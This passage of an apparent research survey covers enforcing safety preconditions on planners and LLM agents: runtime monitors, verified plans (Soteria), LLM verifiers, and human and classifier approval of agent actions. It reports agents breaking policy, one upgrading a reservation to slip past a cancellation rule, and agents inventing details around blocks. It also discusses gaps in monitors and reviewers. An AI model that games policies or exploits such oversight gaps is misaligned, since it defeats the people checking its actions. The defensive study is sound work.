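Another compromise is to require proof only where a mistake would be permanent. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026), a robot may start an irreversible action only after measurements have established every precondition. It may try a reversible action on an assumption, because a failed attempt wastes some time but leaves the physical state intact and reveals the error. The paper proves that this rule works with any planner, including one whose output includes made-up facts. But the rule covers only the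 preconditions on the list, and someone has to decide which actions are reversible. Sending a train into S looks reversible because the train can back out, but a collision there could not be undone.

### Side effects the goal doesn't mention

An action can meet all its preconditions and still do damage that nobody thought to forbid. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a side effect as any change to the state that the goal doesn't specify. The paper's simplest planner tries to preserve everything, while dont-disturb constraints protect only what an author lists.

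After reaching the goal, the planner has to check off every fact that the goal doesn't mention. Each fact adds one point to the plan's penalty if the plan changed it and nothing otherwise, so the plan with the lowest penalty is the one with the fewest side effects.

Counting a plan's side effects doesn't show which ones matter. In one test, a robot truck has to reach a factory but leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter oily squares. The truck can clean up to three squares. An ordinary plan caused 17 side effects and cut off all three places that a beaver and a raccoon might want to reach. Minimising side effects reduced the count to 13, but all three places were still cut off. Klassen and colleagues then had the planner minimise the number of goals that the animals could no longer achieve, and the new plan blocked only one.

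These plans took much longer to find. The ordinary plan took 0.5 seconds, the one with the fewest side effects 20 seconds, and the one that protected the animals' goals 38 seconds. In a warehouse problem, tripling the number of objects by adding irrelevant ones raised the time for minimising side effects from 7 seconds to more than two and a half minutes.

Someone also has to list the goals that others might have. Klassen and colleagues warn in their ethical statement that protecting the listed goals could disrupt unlisted ones. The planner also can't avoid breaking a vase if no predicate distinguishes a broken vase from a whole one. They note that people usually design planning models by hand for specific tasks, often without the predicates to represent many side effects.

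Another approach is for the robot to ask the user. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of a home into those a robot may change, those it must not change and those the user never mentioned. The robot leaves the unmentioned features alone until the user gives permission. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of a room. The quickest route would dirty a clean carpet, and others involve moving a box or opening a door.

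Asking about every feature would exhaust the user's patience, so the robot first works out which features it might benefit from changing. In the example, it never needs to ask about one of the three boxes or one of the doors. If it can ask only a limited number of questions, it chooses those with the smallest regret, which is the most it could lose by not having asked something else.

Suppose the route known to be safe takes 12 minutes, the one across the carpet takes 5, the one through the door takes 8, and the user will answer one question. If the robot asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is off limits but the door would have been fine, which wastes 4 minutes. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that only the carpet was fine, which wastes 7 minutes, so it asks about the carpet.

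The robot can ask only about features in its model. Zhang and colleagues mention that an open door might let the cat escape, and that users may wrongly assume a robot knows how cats behave. A user who says opening the door is fine may not be thinking of the cat, and the robot can't ask about the cat if its model has no predicate for it.

### Rules written after a failure

Some missing conditions are discovered only when something goes wrong. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a language-model agent's failures into checks on its later actions. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science tasks, an agent may have to select the thermometer before the object it is testing. Selecting the object first can end the attempt immediately.

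A language model reads records of failed and successful attempts, picks from six kinds of rule, and fills in the details. One kind requires one action to come before another, and a second forbids repeating an action that had no effect. Ordinary software turns the completed rule into a check and replays it on the records. The system accepts the check only if it would have blocked an action in at least 30% of the failed attempts while blocking few useful actions. The records of successful attempts are essential. When the system was given only failures in an early trial on WebShop, a simulated online shop, its rules wrongly blocked 61.4% of successful attempts.

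Zhao and colleagues compared these checks with giving the agent the same lessons in writing. On ScienceWorld, the agent broke the rule in 70% of attempts with or without the written lesson, and in none with the check. On WebShop, it did so in 40% of attempts with no added lesson, 39% with the written one and 1% with the check. The researchers counted violations with the same check that had blocked the actions, so rates near zero are not surprising. The task scores, which rose by 10.1 and 8.0 points out of 100, are better evidence that the rules were useful. In a further ScienceWorld test, averaged over three runs, the full system still had a violation rate of 16.7%.

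The system produced rules for only 10 of the 30 types of ScienceWorld task. The most common reason for rejecting a rule was that it wouldn't have blocked anything in the failures that prompted it. The system can still fail in ways that don't fit any of the six kinds of rule, or in ways that haven't happened yet. Learning each rule from a failure is acceptable in a simulation, but a railway would have to learn from near misses because its first real failure might be a collision.

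### What stays outside the encoding

All these methods leave gaps, and some papers say so. *SafeInferCom* (2026), which checks robots' plans as a language model writes them, states that its guarantee doesn't cover anything missing from the model it checks them against. The gaps differ in whether a person at the scene could fill them and whether a better model would.

Some facts have no predicate in the model. Suppose a station worker smells hot brakes as T1 pulls out, and the model doesn't represent brake temperature. A dispatcher in a distant control room won't know unless the worker calls. The railway could close this gap by adding a predicate and installing heat detectors, but others would remain. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, call incomplete models inevitable. *Domain Concretization from Examples*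 (2020) describes a program that uses records of people's actions to infer which features a designer left out, although this can only help with features that influenced those actions.

New circumstances can also make a rule wrong even when the model includes every relevant fact. Suppose a railway gives track workers ten minutes to get clear, a figure somebody chose when all the trains were noisy diesels. Then it buys quiet battery trains, which the workers can't hear coming. The model may record each train's type, but nobody has decided whether ten minutes is still enough. The rule's author can correct the number only after someone notices the problem. The workers would probably notice it before the dispatcher did, perhaps after a narrow escape.

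Sometimes every plan breaks a rule. Suppose a train catches fire in a tunnel and can't move. The rules forbid sending a rescue engine into an occupied section and forbid passengers on the track, but they also require the crew to get everyone out within ten minutes. A planner bound by all these rules can only report that no plan exists. Doing nothing would satisfy any set of rules that only forbid changes, but here it breaks the duty to evacuate. The crew can see where the smoke is going and which passengers can walk, though they may not know whether another train is coming.

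More modelling would help with part of this problem. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh try to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, while asking the user about as few side effects as possible. That could quickly establish whether anyone is willing to relax a rule. Whoever writes the rules can also rank them in advance, so that the planner breaks the least important one. But that person has to weigh smoke against passing trains before anybody knows how thick the smoke is or how close the trains are.

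A planner also takes its goal as given. If the control centre requests a plan to move a freight train through S during a storm, and every precondition holds, the planner will produce one even if the freight could wait until morning. The dispatcher may know that the load is only gravel, or may have to phone the customer to find out. A larger model could include delivery deadlines and the risks of running in a storm, and let the planner choose between tonight and tomorrow, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk an on-time delivery is worth.

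## Enforcing preconditions on AI agents

A planner that searches a domain model can only produce plans that the model allows. An AI agent built on a large language model has no such restriction. It responds to a request, such as "cancel my reservation and refund me", by generating its next action as text, and that action may break the rules even when they are in its instructions.

An AI agent usually acts through a tool call, a structured message that names a function and the values to use, such as "cancel reservation RES123". Ordinary software receives the message and runs the function. A developer can add a program that checks each call before the function runs and blocks some of them. The result of the check doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the call.

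*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models follow written instructions without such a check. The researchers gave four models an airline's policy as text and ran each on 50 simulated customer-service tasks. By their count, each model broke the policy between 11 and 29 times. The booking software didn't enforce the policy, so it carried out cancellations that the policy forbade.

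### Checking the plan or checking each call

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, distinguishes systems that check a whole plan before the agent acts from runtime monitors that check each call just before it happens. AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is one of the best-known monitors. Each of its rules specifies a triggering event, a condition to test and a response, such as blocking the action or only logging it. According to the survey, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write code and every hazardous action by agents that control a robot or a simulated body, and each rule took milliseconds to check.

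A monitor works even if the agent decides each step as it goes, but it can only check calls that the agent has already proposed. Like a precondition, it can't make the agent do something later, such as reading every file back after writing it. An agent can also get stuck. For example, it might cancel a customer's old booking and then find that a rule blocks the new one.

Checking the whole plan can catch both problems before anything irreversible happens. But this requires a complete plan, and an agent often can't choose the right action until it sees what an earlier call returned. Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, has the model write a plan with branches for the different results. It also has a runtime monitor in case the model departs from the plan.

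### From an airline's policy to a proof

Soteria's specification has two parts. Each tool has a contract, which states what must be true of the inputs and what the tool guarantees about the result. A payment tool might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation number. The other part is a set of formulas about the whole sequence of calls. For example, before cancelling a reservation, the agent must check that the customer hasn't already flown any of its flights:

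∀c : Cancel-Resv. ∃c′ : No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.id = c.id ∧ c′.result = true

The formula requires every call c that cancels a reservation to follow an earlier call c′ that checked the same reservation and found no flown flights. It resembles PDDL3's sometime-before constraint and has the same weakness, because any earlier check counts, even if the customer has flown since. Other formulas restrict where a value comes from. For instance, a refund amount must derive from a reservation that the agent looked up, so the agent can't refund a made-up amount.

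Suppose a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123, and the policy also limits cancellations to the first 24 hours after booking. The model might write this plan:

| Stage | Call | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Get the reservation | Go to "Check age" |
| Check age | Calculate the hours since booking | Go to "Apply rule" |
| Apply rule | None | If hours ≤ 24, go to "Cancel"; otherwise refuse the request |
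| Cancel | Cancel the reservation | Done |

He and colleagues call such a plan a guarded transition system, because a condition (the guard) controls each branch. This one omits the check for flown flights. Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, a programming language with an automatic proof checker, and tries to prove three things:

- Every call meets its tool's precondition. If Σ(s) describes everything that can be true at stage s, g is the guard and P is the precondition, Dafny has to prove that Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P.
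- The plan can't get stuck. "Apply rule" passes this test because any number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24.
- Every path through the plan satisfies every policy formula. Soteria adds a log for each type of call to the proof. At the end of a path, each entry in the log of cancellations must have a matching earlier entry in the log of flown-flight checks.

The plan fails the last test because the path through "Cancel" ends with one cancellation and no flown-flight check. Soteria rejects it before the agent calls any tool and reports the failed formula to the model. The model can then revise the plan, up to eight times in the main experiments. If some formulas remain unproved after that, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan and relies on the monitor for the rest.

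A validator checks one sequence of actions, whereas this proof covers every branch, whatever the lookups return. The proof holds only if each tool behaves as its contract states, and it can't cover plans with loops.

During execution, the monitor adds each proposed call to the record of earlier ones and tests the formulas again. If the model tries to cancel RES123 without checking for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call and reports that the check must come first. After the model checks and finds that no flights have been flown, it tries again and the monitor allows the cancellation. The model also has access to the remaining steps of its plan, which helps it find an alternative when a call is blocked. If a tool returns a result that contradicts its contract, Soteria abandons the task, because the proof relied on that contract.

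Soteria also has a strict mode, which allows only the calls in the plan. If the customer asks the agent to look up a second reservation while it is cancelling the first, strict mode blocks the harmless lookup. The normal mode allows it because the lookup breaks no formula.

A plan can leave some steps to the model's judgement. For example, the model might decide which flights suit a customer, while Soteria checks only that each flight has enough seats.

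### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks, 114 online shop tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long computer tasks. They compared it with an unguarded agent and three other guards: the runtime monitors AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, and NeMo Guardrails, set up so that a language model judged each call against the policy text. Every agent had the policy in its instructions.

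Soteria's conformance was 100% for every model on every benchmark, meaning that no task contained a violation. The best any other method reached was 93%. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. "Clean" means the agent completed the task without breaking a formula, and every task that Soteria completed was clean.

| Tasks | Model | No guard, all | No guard, clean | Best other guard, clean | Soteria |
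|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 | 34.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Airline | Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 62.0 |
| Airline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0 | 30.0 | 26.0 | 70.0 |
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 88.0 |
| Shop | GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2 | 20.2 | 19.3 | 35.1 |
| Shop | Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7 | 34.2 | 38.6 | 45.6 |
| Shop | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6 | 31.6 | 29.8 | 56.1 |
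| Shop | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 38.6 | 90.4 |
| Toolathlon | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Toolathlon | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 16.3 |
| Toolathlon | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 9.3 |
| Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2 | 11.6 | 9.3 | 18.6 |

Soteria completed more airline and shop tasks than the unguarded agent, even when the unguarded agent's violations don't count against it. Much of the gain in the shop seems to come from having a plan. Without one, Opus 4.6 often gathered all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that called for one. When Soteria's plan told it which change to make and when, it always made the change. The other guards could block a bad call but didn't provide a plan. For three of the four models, even the best of these guards completed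 fewer clean shop tasks than the unguarded agent.

On Toolathlon, two models completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without a guard. Haiku 4.5 completed 4 of the 43 tasks instead of 7, and Opus 4.6 completed 8 instead of 13. Soteria does better for these models only if tasks with violations count as failures. Eight of the 13 tasks Opus completed without a guard had violations. The most common violations on this benchmark were writing a file without first checking what was there and not reading it back afterwards. An agent that skips these steps may destroy something, but it may also produce a good file.

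Most of these figures come from a single run. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three revisions of each plan instead of eight to save money. Soteria averaged 50.8% clean completions and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. But AgentSpec averaged 4.4 violations per run and Soteria none.

The researchers also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the 50 airline tasks:

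| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: clean completions | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: clean completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Plus plan verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Plus ready-made sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| Plus runtime monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verification alone left 10 and 24 violations. Some plans were only partly verified, and the model could depart from any of them. The sub-plans are verified procedures for standard jobs, such as cancellations, that the model can combine. In a separate comparison with GPT-5.4-mini, they raised the share of plans that passed verification from 38 of 60 to 65 of 68. The agent with sub-plans still committed 12 violations, which suggests that the main cause was the model departing from its plan. Only the monitor removed the violations. The researchers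 didn't test Soteria's monitor without a plan, so the table doesn't show how many tasks the monitor alone would have completed.

Soteria makes a new plan at each turn of a conversation, so an airline task with GPT-5.4-mini cost about four times as much with Soteria as without a guard. On Toolathlon, where the agent plans once, Opus 4.6 cost less than half as much with Soteria as without it.

### Conformance to one's own formulas

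A language model drafted Soteria's formulas, and the researchers then compared them with the policies clause by clause, correcting errors and adding missing formulas. The final sets had 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon. Each set took a few hours, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the drafts. That is little work for rules that apply to every later task, but a real company's policies may be longer and less tidy than a benchmark's.

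While auditing the results, He and colleagues found that some formulas misstated the policy and others were missing, and fixed both. The monitor would have achieved 100% conformance even with the faulty set, because it blocks calls that break a formula and the score counts only violations of those same formulas. A rule that nobody encoded can't lower the score. Perfect conformance therefore shows that the monitor enforces its specification, but not that the specification prevents harm.

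In one unguarded run, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The policy allows customers to cancel business-class reservations, and the agent upgraded one of the two to business class before cancelling both. The researchers call the upgrade a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, but their eligibility formula accepts any reservation that a lookup shows as business class. If the agent had looked the reservation up again after the upgrade and checked for flown flights, it would have satisfied both cancellation formulas.

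The formulas also cover only tool calls. If the policy requires a clear "yes" from the customer before a cancellation, the formulas can't check for it, because the record of calls doesn't include the conversation. To measure safety, someone would have to judge the agent's actions without relying on the formulas, and include the calls that the monitor refused. The benchmarks' evaluators do part of this by checking whether the agent achieved the intended result. However, the benchmark gave the agent full marks for the run with the upgrade.

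### A language model as the checker

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, March 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. It tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 simulated airline and shop conversations. In one of three arrangements, the model acted freely. In the other two, it also planned each step and then judged its own proposed action as a "verifier", but only one of these included the policy rules in the verifier's instructions. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the agent completed the task without a violation, followed by the percentage in which it completed the task with or without one.

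| Model and domain | No verifier | Verifier without policy rules | Verifier with policy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0 of 22.7 | 0.7 of 25.3 | 0.0 of 23.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0 of 21.2 | 0.0 of 20.0 | 0.6 of 21.5 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7 of 28.7 | 5.3 of 26.0 | 4.7 of 25.3 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6 of 4.9 | 4.4 of 5.5 | 2.9 of 5.5 |

The verifier blocked up to 94% of the forbidden actions that the model proposed, but safe success stayed below 5% in all but one setting. A single forbidden action that gets through disqualifies a conversation, even if the verifier blocks the rest. Many of the violations involved customer or order details that the model had made up instead of looking up. The extra planning and checking also doubled or nearly tripled the amount of text the models processed, which is the "tax" in the title.

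Dantas and colleagues treat this as the most important finding about enforcement and cite it as evidence that enforcement reduces safe success. The table doesn't support that claim, because safe success was always at least as high with a verifier as without one. They also suggest that agents invent details to get around blocked actions, but Sah and colleagues often saw invented details in the setup where nothing was blocked.

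The study doesn't test formal preconditions either. Its verifier was a language model reading rules, not a program evaluating formulas. After rejecting three proposals in a row, the verifier let the last one through. This happened in fewer than 1.5% of the conversations with a verifier, so it barely affected the figures, but a hard precondition would never allow it. Sah and colleagues recommend replacing the verifier's judgement with a program that checks whether each identifier came from an earlier lookup. Some of Soteria's formulas impose a similar requirement.

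The results show that stopping bad actions doesn't enable a weak agent to find good ones. Soteria's figures are consistent with this, since GPT-5.4-mini completed 35.1% of the shop tasks and Opus 4.6 completed 90.4% with the same formulas and the same kind of monitor.

### Checking and training robot planners

*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) puts a precondition check, about 250 lines of ordinary code, between a language model and a simulated household robot. To pick something up, the robot must have found it and must not be holding anything else. To put an object into a container, it must first open the container. On 38 tasks with four models, the check blocked 206 actions before the robot attempted them.

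Many of these actions, which Bui and colleagues call unsafe, would simply have failed. For example, a robot can't pick up a cup it hasn't found, but trying may harm nobody. Their better evidence comes from the simulator, which independently determines whether each step works. For a planner with no other safeguards, the check raised the share of successful steps by 10.7 percentage points. For three planners that already worked in a more structured way, the gains were 1.6 to 8.1 points and weren't statistically significant.

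A check can also help train the planner. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote safety rules as PDDL3 constraints, such as "nothing may ever stand on a fragile block". A conventional planner solved problems with these rules, and VAL checked the solutions. The researchers trained language models only on plans that passed, then had the models write their own plans and used the formal check results as a reward.

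*SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method for models small enough to run on a robot's own computer. It keeps only training problems in which the safety rule makes the original plan invalid but leaves another way to reach the goal. A model trained on ordinary plans without safety rules broke the rule in 80% of the plans that reached the goal. With training on the selected problems, this fell to 0.8%. After the full training, three small models produced valid, safe plans for 70.5% to 76.0% of 200 test problems. About a quarter of the plans were wrong, mostly because an ordinary precondition was false, so the robot still needs the check after training.

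Xu and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm that stacks blocks. In 30 trials with the fully trained model, the verifier accepted 19 plans, and the arm completed 14 of them. The other five failed because the arm placed a block inaccurately or couldn't reach the top of the stack, neither of which broke an encoded constraint. The researchers note that their evaluation doesn't cover errors in perception or movement, or physical risks missing from the model.

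### Refusing when unsure

Some checks reject only actions that are certain to be wrong, while others rely on incomplete information and will refuse some good actions. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured the difference on 9,930 commands of the kind that agents type into a command line, four fifths of them deliberately invalid. A test of whether the grammar was correct and the named program existed caught half of the invalid commands and refused no valid ones. Adding a test that looked up each option in the program's help text raised the share caught to 95.8%, but it also refused 10% of the valid commands.

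All of these false blocks involved real options that the checker had failed to extract from the help text. It treated a missing entry as proof that the option didn't exist, much as PDDL treats a missing fact as false. When Althoubi had the checker abstain on one ambiguous form of option, false blocks fell to 7% and it caught just as many errors. But none of the invalid commands in the test used that form, so the test couldn't show whether the change would let errors through.

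If only two or three commands in a hundred were invalid, most refusals would still be mistakes, as with the dispatchers' requests to enter a section. Althoubi suggests blocking a command only when its grammar is wrong or the program doesn't exist, and warning the agent about suspicious options.

Refusing edits was a bigger drawback when the edits were to computer code. If an edit says "replace lines 40 to 52" and someone has since added a line above them, the edit silently changes the wrong lines. In the tests, a one-line shift caused 99.1% of such edits to corrupt the file. An edit that quotes the text to be replaced is safer, because the software can refuse it if the quoted text isn't there. Althoubi built a guard that applies an edit only when it finds one clear match, and it made one silent error in 8,320 trials. But on files that had changed since the agent read them, the guard applied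 only 51% of single edits. A more permissive method applied 98% but silently misplaced 2.3%.

Refusing half of the edits may be acceptable if the agent can easily read the file again and retry. A train waiting at a section boundary can't always retry so easily. These checks also show only that the software can carry out an action as written, so a correctly typed command that deletes the wrong folder would pass.

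### How certain the findings are

Dantas and colleagues assessed nine main claims in this field with GRADE, a system medical researchers use to grade evidence. They rated two claims "moderate" and seven "very low", the bottom grade, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. Both moderate claims concern what language models do without enforcement. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark. The other is that models usually write temporal formulas with correct syntax, though such formulas may not mean what the author intended.

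One of the seven low-rated claims is that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance in restricted settings. It rests on AgentSpec and one other system. Another, that enforcement reduces safe success, rests only on the study by Sah and colleagues. Each of the seven lost one grade for weaknesses in the studies, one for narrow or artificial test settings and one for resting on too few studies. The ratings may be generous, because every claim started at "high", whereas GRADE normally starts observational studies at "low". When the survey team repeated its search in September, it found ten eligible papers that the original search should have included.

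Such compliance figures can vary widely between evaluations. AgentSpec's developers reported full compliance in simulated driving, but when He and colleagues translated their own formulas into AgentSpec's rules, between 46.5% and 93.0% of tasks were free of violations, depending on the model and benchmark. Soteria has no rating because it appeared after the survey's main search. Under the same criteria, its results would lose at least two grades and rate "low" or below, because they come from a single study in simulated settings.

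## How well people decide case by case, and at what cost

The usual safeguard on AI agents is simpler than Soteria. The agent pauses, and a person approves or refuses its next action. People can notice dangers that no formula covers, but in recent experiments, reviewers approved between 24% and 86% of the actions they should have refused. The share seems to depend on what the reviewers see and how many requests they have already answered.

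### What a reviewer sees and records

A reviewer, like a validator, receives information, spends time on it, gives an answer and leaves a record, and each of these steps can go wrong.

Commercial agents often ask for approval with a single line showing the raw command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. The paper analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them and automatic approval to 80. Some users had turned on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

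Even a clear description of the next action may not be enough for a reviewer to judge it. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and several steps later asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the reviewer has to know about the earlier step to see the problem. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four displays on cases like this. Each of 80 volunteers used one display to make 12 decisions, and half of the proposed actions broke the user's restriction.

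| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

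Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of the statement is less certain, because the adjusted difference between the last two displays was 7.9 percentage points but ranged from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Better-informed reviewers also refused more of the permitted actions, raising false blocks from 8.3% to 14.2%.

A program that tracks which files derive from which data produced the statement of the combined effect. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues let this program block actions by itself. One agent then carried out forbidden actions in 6 of 120 attack runs, compared with 52 without the program, and completed 100 of 120 ordinary tasks, compared with 104.

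The record of a human approval usually shows that somebody allowed the action, but not what they knew or why they agreed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure rather than a real preference. An organisation that writes rules from its approval logs could therefore end up permitting actions that reviewers approved only because they were tired or rushed.

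### What people can add

The best argument for case-by-case judgement is that people can use facts nobody encoded, weigh conflicting duties and question the goal, as in the earlier examples of the hot brakes, the tunnel fire and the load of gravel. To do any of this, a dispatcher needs a source of information beyond the request, enough time to use it and the authority to refuse.

A programmer who sees one line of code and wants to get back to work may have the authority to approve it but little information or time to judge it. Results from quick approval prompts therefore don't show how well a dispatcher with a telephone and ten minutes would decide.

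### Anthropic's approval study

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest recent test of approval prompts, an experiment comparing them with "auto mode" in Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent. Claude Code used to require users' approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each action.

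A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused the command in 143 sessions (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

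Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows from these figures:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the classifier and a person would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. At this level of attention, the person would have added about half a percentage point to the share the classifier stopped alone.

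Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to insert the dangerous command, so part of the drop could reflect differences between testers with short and long sessions.

There are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as the general rate at which people catch danger. The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't destroy anything of their own. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that can work for hours without interruption. The experiment's figures leave out false blocks, which are safe commands that either side refused.

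Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, and applies more than twenty rules written in ordinary language, such as one against mass deletion of cloud storage. It therefore also differs from a set of formal preconditions, which would catch a listed command every time but might miss a script with the same effect. The 89% shows that an automatic check can outperform inattentive people, but not how well a planner's preconditions would have done.

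That earlier article gives some of the missing figures for the classifier as it was then. In a sample of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions, so real cases may be harder to catch than planted ones. Anthropic said auto mode does not replace careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that people review those changes themselves.

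Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A language model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference only weakly supports the experiment's result, because users chose their own mode and may have used different modes for different work.

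Reviewers did much better in other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested.

| Experiment | Requests to refuse | What the reviewer saw | Share refused |
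|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 per session | A command | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, simplest display | 6 of 12 | A short description | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | A plain-language description | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest display | 6 of 12 | The restriction, earlier steps and combined effect | 75.8% |

These experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. But the people who did worst saw commands instead of plain descriptions and had to catch one request in a long session. Those conditions are also closer to how programmers use agents, since most of the agents' commands are safe.

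### Where to put the reviewer

Asking a tired reviewer more often can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model of fatigue, though without testing it on people. Anthropic's figures allow a rough illustration. Suppose a session has 200 actions, one of which is dangerous and equally likely to come at any point. The reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the agent asks about every action, the chance of catching the dangerous one is

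(50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) / 200 = 8%

Suppose a filter selects 20 actions for review, and the dangerous one is among them 90% of the time. The reviewer's chance of catching it rises to 0.9 × 17%, or 15.3%. Blocking all 20 actions would raise the chance of stopping the dangerous one to 90%, but would also block at least 19 safe ones. The reviewer's value here depends on how well they can identify the safe actions.

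Another option is to have people review whole plans. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans it presents. This suggests that people do engage when asked about what the agent intends to do. A plan describes the purpose of the work in ordinary language, and there are far fewer plans than commands. Reviewing a plan also lets people question the goal, which a single command rarely reveals.

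However, the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch danger, because they may also reject a plan for being untidy or because they have changed their mind. A 3% rejection rate could be about right if nearly all the commands are safe. A fair comparison would require planting the same dangers in plans and in single requests.

Plans can also mislead people. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Correcting flawed plans and execution mistakes improved results on some tasks. But a plausible plan could lead participants to trust an agent that was wrong, and their changes sometimes made a plan worse. Soteria's tests showed that an agent can also depart from a good plan after a person has approved it, so software still has to check each action.

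Reviewers can also check the work at chosen points along the way. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) noticed that people handle an agent's mistake in four steps: they confirm that something is wrong, find where it began, correct it and have the agent redo the rest. Frequent checks take time, but infrequent ones leave more work to redo. Their model places checks to minimise the expected total time. In a test with 48 people, this cut completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The model minimises time rather than harm, and it assumes that the agent can redo a bad step. Irreversible actions have to be checked beforehand, even if that is slower.

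People could instead write their own rules in advance. In Yan's experiment, one group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Their rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the total time, including writing the rules, was not reliably shorter.

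This group also blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 59.6% for people who approved everything one at a time. Most of the excessive actions that went ahead did so because a participant approved them when asked. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the groups may not have been fully comparable. The result still shows that letting users write rules doesn't guarantee that those rules will determine which actions go ahead.

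### Formulas and expert judgement

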